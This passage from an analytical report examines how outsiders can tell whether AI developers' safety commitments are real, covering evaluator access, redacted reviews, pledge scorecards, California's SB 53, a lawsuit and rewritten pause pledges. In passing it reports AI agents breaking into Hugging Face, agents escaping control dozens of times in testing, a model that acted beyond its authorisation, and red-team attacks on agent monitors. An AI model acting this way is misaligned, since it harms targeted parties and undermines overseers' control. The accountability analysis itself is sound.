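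Transluce writes that its access in OpenAI's pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This criticism is more credible because Transluce hopes to return for a broader assessment in early 2027 and has little reason to understate the access it received. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot is a real step, but OpenAI has so far delivered less than its chief executive promised.

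### Whether bad findings come out

Testing access is an input, like spending. It lets an outsider find a problem, but the public doesn't learn of it until the outsider reports it, and nobody is safer until the company acts.

Suppose 90 percent of developers that take safety seriously would let in embedded evaluators, and so would 60 percent of those that only want to look serious. Access is then only 1.5 times as likely at a serious developer. Suppose also that each developer's evaluators find an embarrassing problem that nobody else could have discovered. If half of the serious developers would let them publish it, but only 5 percent of the others would, publication is ten times as likely at a serious developer. These percentages are invented, but the second ratio should be larger than the first because publication hurts the company in a way that letting evaluators in doesn't. Counting adverse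 reports would be a mistake, though, since a developer with few problems will have few such reports.

A company that controls publication can distort the record by blocking reports or editing them. If evaluators carry out ten assessments, four find serious problems and the company blocks three of those four, the public sees seven reports with one bad result. The failure rate appears to be 14 percent instead of 40. Editing makes each published report less reliable. Blocking is easier to detect if evaluators announce every assessment before it starts, as Transluce did, because readers will then notice a missing report.

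In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published an adverse report on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand logs of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said that, apart from exclusions they had marked, the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

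Protecting trade secrets doesn't require changes to emphasis and tone, although an author may accept such changes because they are fair. Readers would need the earlier draft to judge whether these were. The report is still evidence in OpenAI's favour because the company gave outsiders the material for an embarrassing account, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears because the victim was another company that could have told the story itself.

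METR's reviews of Anthropic concern matters that the company could more easily have kept quiet. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what the revision changed.

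A later dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less confident, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure considered plausible. METR, which could read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

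Of the three reports, this one is the most useful for telling symbolic from substantive responses, because it compares a company's public claim with its private estimate. METR could not have done that without access. Readers still have to take much of the report on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

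### Whether they change decisions

If a company publishes an evaluator's criticism and then carries on as before, the evaluation was symbolic. The May review led METR to expect a better document, which is a small change compared with delaying a model or restricting its use. For the disputed threshold, an analyst can check whether Anthropic accepts METR's judgement in its next report or explains why it doesn't.

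Security tests are easier to follow up. METR lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. Both revealed new weaknesses. A repeat test could show whether the same attacks still work. The analyst should also check whether engineers had already scheduled the repairs before the test.

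### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the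 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts may be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the messages and the wording of the rule. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches, and whether its staff had clear guidance on what they could tell METR.

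For testing access, the effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. If they thought speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired, METR would learn less even if its contract stayed the same. OpenAI's November terms include a section on discussions with employees, so assessors can report whether people spoke freely. METR joined that pilot five weeks after the dismissals. It presumably expected to do useful work there, but its decision to join doesn't show which side it believed.

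### Which limits are justified?

Companies have good reasons to restrict access, including security, because every evaluator with sensitive files is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

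Protecting trade secrets is a more contentious reason for restrictions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had already promised publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". The companies feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Keeping such information private could also benefit the public if those developers are less careful.

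Evaluators' capacity is also limited. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic. METR has argued that outside testing is limited more by companies' willingness to share access than by its own capacity. New funding should make limited capacity less of an excuse. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

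Critics reply that these limits let a company appear open while keeping control of the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can certify accounts against agreed rules, but an AI evaluator has to use judgement, so other researchers need to see the evidence. Gyges adds that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

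The companies' reasons for limiting access are sound, but each justifies only certain limits. Security justifies making evaluators work on company devices, but not a company veto over their conclusions. Trade secrets justify cutting a training method from a report, but are a poor reason to soften its tone. Limited capacity explains why a company admits only a few teams at a time, but not why it should pick them itself.

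Reuters describes a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would make evaluation capacity scarcer and companies harder to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same period.

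When a company has to keep some evidence secret, an outside reviewer who has seen all of it can judge the redactions. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR assessed the redactions against set criteria, including their scope and whether the stated reasons justified them. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but such a review makes it harder for a company to withhold embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret.

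OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing any results about internal-only models is the hardest limit to defend. OpenAI could protect technical details by redacting them, but the ban also covers a bare finding that a model deceives its users. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public won't see the results that matter most. The board's safety committee will see them, so OpenAI could still change what it does in response, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it did.

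## Scorecards, pledge trackers and legal filings on AI developers

Few outsiders will see as much of an AI developer as METR does, so most people have to rely on *trackers*, outside projects that record or score whether companies keep their pledges. A tracker reduces hundreds of documents to one number or grade per company, and the result depends heavily on what the tracker accepts as evidence. OpenAI came first of 16 companies on one scorecard, with 83 percent, but got a C on another and 12 out of 20 in a practical test.

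| Instrument | Evidence it uses | Cheapest way to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard of the White House commitments | The companies' own publications | Publish more |
| AI Safety Index | Publications, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey | Publish more and answer the survey |
| Test of vulnerability channels | Replies to reports that the tester sent | Staff the inbox properly |
| California's SB 53 | Documents that the law requires, with fines for misleading statements | Write rules that demand little |

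### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
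|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws, with help from outside experts | 35% |
| Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | To protect the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
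| Watermarking | To make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish what their models can and can't do | 64% |
| Societal risks | To do research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Society's challenges | To support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator, partly with an AI search tool. Two researchers then separately decided whether the evidence was sufficient, citing a source and a quotation each time.

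The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent. Because about half of the final answers were yes, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5. The whole team discussed the disagreements, many of which came from the wording of the commitments. For instance, what a company must do to "protect children" is unclear. Meta earned that point for working with child protection groups, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

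OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. The average was 53 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. Eleven companies scored zero on model weight security, according to the paper's text. A table in the same paper gives a different result, with an average of 23 percent, solely because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it zero. The average for watermarking is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

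The main limit is that only the companies' own deliberate disclosures counted. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis to treat companies equally, and they acknowledge that "companies themselves control their scores". Suppose one company does 27 of the 30 things and publishes evidence of 15, while another does 20 and publishes evidence of all of them. The first scores 50 percent and the second 67. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a low score may not mean a company broke a promise. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights.

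The rule can also inflate a company's score. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research, although former staff say it denied its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised during the same period. The rule excluded those accounts because they appeared in the press.

The scorecard also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first-round companies' business practices fit the commitments better. If those practices were in place before July 2023, the companies promised to do what they were already doing. Testing this would require the same scores for 2022.

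### Seven reviewers and 37 indicators

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six subject areas. Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, and seven outside experts, who could weight the indicators as they saw fit, graded the companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

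| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
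| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− | F | No |

The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for "existential safety", which means being prepared for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The companies are better at describing what they do than at convincing the reviewers that it would be enough. The reviewers also criticised several companies for weakening pledges to pause development.

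The index accepts press reports, so it can weigh a company's conduct against its written policies. According to the index, Meta's written policy on whistleblowers is reasonable, but Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. A scorecard limited to Meta's own publications would have recorded only the policy.

The survey covers matters that companies seldom publish, such as internal use of new models and financial ties to outside evaluators. The institute publishes the answers, so critics can hold a company to them. Five of the nine companies replied. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not, and its grade fell from D to F. Some of that fall may reflect less information rather than worse conduct.

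Even with the survey, the index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. The institute can't verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are true. The index also leaves out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting model weights, because there is little public information about them.

OpenAI scored highest in the risk assessment area in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade could still be correct, because the area's six indicators cover matters such as which dangerous abilities a company tests for and whether outsiders take part, and none covers whether the model can escape from the test. But a reader who took the grade as a measure of how safely OpenAI ran its experiments would have been badly misled.

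### Does the publisher's campaigning affect the grades?

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company trying to build superintelligence loses credit for not supporting a ban on developing it. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

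The effect on the results is probably small. Both indicators are among the ten under information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. The survey could then explain why Z.ai, which answered it, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not, but not why Anthropic finished two points ahead of xAI. The institute would lose little by dropping both indicators, and doing so would remove an easy criticism.

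A larger concern is that the reviewers may share the institute's views. The institute chose them, and at least one, Sneha Revanur, is president of a campaign group, Encode, that advocates AI regulation. As safeguards, the institute says it picked people without conflicts of interest, leaves all the grading to them and gives them scales based on fixed standards. It also publishes the evidence they saw, so sceptics can regrade the companies.

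The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed or whether the ranking depends on one person. Not every reviewer graded every area. If only three people graded an area, one who marked a company a full point lower than the others did would lower its grade there by a third of a point. The institute could publish the grades without names, or at least the highest and lowest for each company.

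The index's ranking of companies deserves more trust than its letter grades. A panel that worries about AI more than most experts do may grade every company harshly, which lowers the grades but doesn't change the order. A bias against particular companies would be more serious because it could change the order. For example, the index faults Mistral's leaders for playing down the most extreme risks, but someone who agrees with Mistral about those risks would see this as a disagreement over facts, not a failure of safety practice.

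### Sending reports to see who answers

A tracker can also create its own evidence. Many of the companies that made the White House commitments had also made promises to the British government about receiving reports of *vulnerabilities*, flaws that someone could exploit. These include ordinary security holes in a company's computers and weaknesses in a model, such as prompts that bypass its safety rules.

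In February 2024, a researcher acting in a personal capacity tested whether these arrangements worked by looking up each company's published procedure, submitting test reports and scoring each company out of 20. Google and Nvidia got full marks, Stability AI got 1, and the average was about 11. A company would have earned 17 points and a place in the top five just by listing a contact address and answering its messages. Press offices were much easier to reach, and the researcher could find a press contact for every company within minutes.

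The results look quite different from Wang and colleagues' scores for third-party reporting:

| Company | Score from its publications up to the end of 2024 | Score in the February 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 12 out of 20 |
| Anthropic | 100% | 13 out of 20 |
| Microsoft | 100% | 18 out of 20 |
| Google | 50% | 20 out of 20 |
| Nvidia | 0% | 20 out of 20 |

Across the 15 companies that both exercises cover, the correlation is only about 0.44. Some of the difference is legitimate, because Wang and colleagues looked for *bug bounties* (payments for reporting flaws) and similar rewards, while the tester checked whether a report would get through. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have improved during 2024. But someone with only the documents would have ranked Nvidia's arrangements among the worst, although they were among the easiest to use.

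A company can't easily pass a test like this with statements alone. To answer a report properly, it needs someone who reads the messages, understands the flaw and knows which engineer to tell. If it can't tell which reports are tests, it can't reserve that effort for them. The easiest way to pass every time is to run the working system it promised.

A single test is unreliable, though. If all 16 organisations on the list answered 80 percent of reports, about three would still look unresponsive by chance. Sending each company three reports, some weeks apart, would cut the chance that such a company misses all three to less than 1 percent. The reports should describe real flaws where possible, because fake ones waste the time of the people who handle real ones.

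This test covered only a small part of what the companies had promised, and a reply does not prove that anyone repaired the flaw. Outsiders can test an inbox, a hotline or a released model this way, but they can't use a test report to find out whether a company would delay a dangerous launch.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to keep some of their own promises. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these higher-revenue companies must publish and follow a *safety framework*, which explains how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. They must also publish a summary of their risk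 assessments and the results with each new model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The law bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks, which makes what they publish more useful as evidence. A company that withholds part of a required document must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the company removed a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

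*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies disclose what they do and the state checks it. But only the state will see most of the best evidence. Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures, but without company names they will be little help in judging a particular developer.

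The definition of a serious incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody usually falls outside them. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, starting in 2030. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI has advertised a salary of $445,000 for a single specialist, so a fine of that size would matter mainly for the bad publicity.

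Companies also decide what their frameworks require. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the law sets a very low floor because a company must only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A careful company therefore has a reason to promise less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says the ban on misleading statements also gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which reduces this problem, but some company lawyers will probably still worry.

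### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which this model could not. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

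In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. In September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had promised to place each new model in a risk tier from one to three for each kind of risk, but had assigned no tiers to any major model since, including the newly released GPT-6 Astra. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the models' safety reports.

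OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The framework's wording partly supports each side. It provides for tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", defines none for manipulation and does not expressly require OpenAI to publish a tier for each model. But it commits OpenAI to reviewing the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to recording the results of its assessments in the reports that SB 53 requires. The law requires OpenAI to publish a summary of those results.

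For cyberattacks, the missing tier hardly matters, because readers learned much the same thing under a different label. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra rates the model "Critical", meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is nearly the new framework's description of tier three.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no such category. OpenAI should therefore either have published a summary of its assessment under the new framework or explain why its own rules allowed it to skip the assessment. It might rely on the words "where appropriate", or argue that a particular model fell below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which outsiders cannot check. Both accusations remain allegations. But the law gave OpenAI more reason to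 put the tiers in writing, which gave the Midas Project more to compare with the safety reports.

### Evidence from a lawsuit

California's Attorney General can demand records that pledge trackers will not see. In November 2026 the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares OpenAI's public statements with its alleged conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

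The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure would have been useful to the experts who graded OpenAI's risk assessment. It is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many tests it ran. Closer monitoring also finds more incidents, as it does in factory inspections.

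The state still has to prove the allegations in its complaint. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering legal demands for records with little more than public material and heavily edited messages. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has something to hide, since lawyers often resist broad demands whatever the files contain. If the case goes to trial, sworn testimony and internal documents may settle questions that scorecards can't.

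### When companies aim at the indicators

An indicator may stop distinguishing between companies once they know it earns points, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose 80 percent of developers that take safety seriously publish a safety framework, compared with 20 percent of the others. Serious developers are then four times as likely to publish one. If a well-known scorecard starts awarding points for frameworks and the shares rise to 95 and 76 percent, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the indicator is almost useless. SB 53 goes further and requires the largest developers to publish a framework. That may be good policy, but the existence of a framework no longer shows which of those developers are serious.

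The web page for the Future of Life Institute's index lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these mainly involve publishing documents. For example, the institute advises DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Other suggestions would be harder to follow, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its internal safety advisers. If a company's grade rises, an analyst should check which kind of advice it followed.

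Companies can aim at an indicator without harm when the indicator is itself what people want. If companies answer vulnerability reports only because someone might be testing them, engineers still learn about the flaws. Aiming at an indicator causes problems when the indicator is an easy substitute for something harder, or when it sets a minimum.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, describes a case of the second kind. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's Attorney General that within a year its nonprofit parent would add one director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Only two of the 11 directors are now separate, and the campaigners conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The low number supports their conclusion, but Christiano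 has a background in AI safety, and a company that cared only about the number could have chosen someone less likely to object.

One remedy is to rotate the indicators. Suppose a tracker scores companies on ten of its 40 indicators. If the ten never change, a company can prepare for those and ignore the other 30. If the tracker draws ten at random each year and announces them only after collecting its evidence, a company that prepared for ten will, on average, have prepared for only two or three of those drawn.

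Rotating indicators makes it harder to compare one year with the next, which is why the AI Safety Index keeps its indicators largely stable. A tracker could combine rotation with year-to-year comparison by scoring 20 fixed indicators and 20 that rotate. If the two sets are equally hard, a company that passes 18 of the fixed indicators but only eight of the rotating ones has probably been preparing for the indicators it knew in advance. Rotation does little when every indicator rewards publishing something, because a company with a large communications department can produce a document on all 40 subjects.

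Unannounced checks suit that problem better. In Gujarat, the plants knew when their auditors were coming, but the engineering colleges rechecked readings without warning. A tracker could open an ordinary customer account and check whether a released model has the safeguards its safety report describes. It could also ask a company's whistleblower hotline a routine question and time the reply. It should vary the accounts and the wording, or staff will learn to recognise the test.

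People who run such checks take a legal risk, because breaking a model's safeguards usually violates the company's terms of use. Wang and colleagues cite Longpre and others, who found that companies' policies on outside testing are unclear and that fear of legal action can discourage researchers. A developer that welcomes scrutiny could promise in writing not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. That promise would be easy to check, since a banned researcher would have good reason to complain.

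## Release delays, rewritten pledges and lobbying as evidence

Delaying a model, keeping an inconvenient pledge or backing a strict law can cost a developer far more than publishing a document. Economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why such costs can make an act informative. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If studying is easier for able people, some amount of it is worthwhile for them but not for others. A degree that requires that much study then reveals ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

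Applied to a developer that says it cares about safety, the argument goes like this:

1. Outsiders can't see how committed a developer is, but they can see some of what it does.
2. A developer gains something if outsiders believe it is committed, such as customers, recruits or lighter regulation.
3. Some acts cost an uncommitted developer more than it would gain from being believed.
4. A committed developer finds the same acts worthwhile, because it also values the harm they prevent.
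5. Therefore only committed developers perform these acts, and an outsider who sees one can infer commitment.

The third premise fails most often. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to any developer, and a committed developer values the risk avoided by a delay at another $250 million. The table shows each developer's net gain from delaying a model, in millions of dollars.

| The delay | Committed developer | Uncommitted developer |
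|---|---|---|
| Costs $300 million in sales | +50, so it delays | −200, so it releases |
| Costs $50 million in sales | +300, so it delays | +50, so it delays |
| Costs $300 million in sales but avoids $250 million in lawsuits | +300, so it delays | +50, so it delays |

Only the first delay distinguishes the two developers. The third costs just as much in sales, so an analyst who looked only at lost revenue would mistake it for the first. The analyst therefore has to ask, for every costly act, what the developer would have lost by not acting.

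### Delays and abilities given up

Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt a release. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and adds that Kolter described no pushback from the company.

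Kolter testified under oath, so the delays very probably happened, although the testimony also helped OpenAI answer the charge that it had abandoned its mission. As the critics point out, the public doesn't know when the committee used its powers or why. A three-day delay while staff find a missing test result would barely affect the company. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests never disrupted their plans much. The planned and actual release dates, with the committee's reasons, would show which.

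On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "critical" hacking ability. It slowed the model's release and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a further step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

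Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. The pause must have cost much less than that, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. The delay to Astra was also short. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations 27 days after the announcement, on September 3, and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

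An uncommitted developer might have done the same. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to repair its safeguards before it could run more training without risking a second attack and the lawsuits that might follow. According to Fortune (2026), its changes included more monitoring of agents and more isolated testing environments. Officials were also watching, and a company that expects them to request a slower release loses little by slowing down first. In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

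In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the decision a delay. The difference affects the cost to OpenAI, which would lose all revenue from the model by scrapping it but only postpone that revenue by delaying it.

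The fault also made GPT-6.1 a worse product, since few customers want an agent that does things they did not authorise. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli compares the decision to a carmaker's duty not to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. That is a good argument for withholding the model, but a carmaker that cared only about profit would fix the brakes too, so the decision is only modest evidence of commitment. Withholding a model that customers would have loved, because of a risk to other people, would be much stronger evidence. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision in the same roundup but wanted some way to find out how OpenAI had made it.

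The Chinese developer Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable at hacking instead of delaying its release. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the test. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

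Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it could not limit the hacking abilities to trusted users as OpenAI did. Anything it wanted to withhold had to be left out of the model. Removal is harder to reverse than a delay, although a skilled user could retrain the model on the missing material. Moonshot's motive is still unclear. A developer that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to avoid giving their governments an excuse for a ban, and if few customers pay for hacking, the lost points cost it little revenue. An analyst should check whether the model also got worse at ordinary programming, which customers do pay for, and whether Moonshot kept an unfiltered version for itself.

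### Coding a rewritten pledge

A pledge to pause doesn't constrain a company until the company has to pause. The pledge's revision history shows whether and how the company changed it as that point approached. Companies tend to describe revisions as updates or clarifications, so anyone classifying them needs a test that doesn't depend on the company's description.

One such test uses a list of imagined situations, such as "the model can help build a biological weapon, the safeguards are unfinished and a competitor has just released a similar model". The coder asks whether each version of the policy would let the company go ahead. A revision weakens the policy if it permits something the old version forbade, strengthens it if it forbids something the old version permitted, and clarifies it if every answer stays the same but is easier to reach. A revision that does several of these gets a code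 for each. The same method works for duties to report or to test.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to practise on because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. It added in a footnote that the danger posed by other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The table codes some of the later changes.

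| Version | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Weaker |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Safeguards may drop if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and no longer only in an "extreme emergency" | Weaker |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause if Anthropic can't keep risks acceptable | Weaker |
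| 3.0, February 2026 | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models | Stronger |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Says that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Clearer |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps govern Anthropic may request outside reviews | Stronger |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, must see the full risk reports | Weaker |

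Some of these codes differ from the company's own labels. Anthropic (2026) calls the change on insiders a "minor revision". The change may be small, but it lets the company meet the standard with less security. Counting the codes would be a mistake, because the end of the pause commitment matters more than all the other rows combined.

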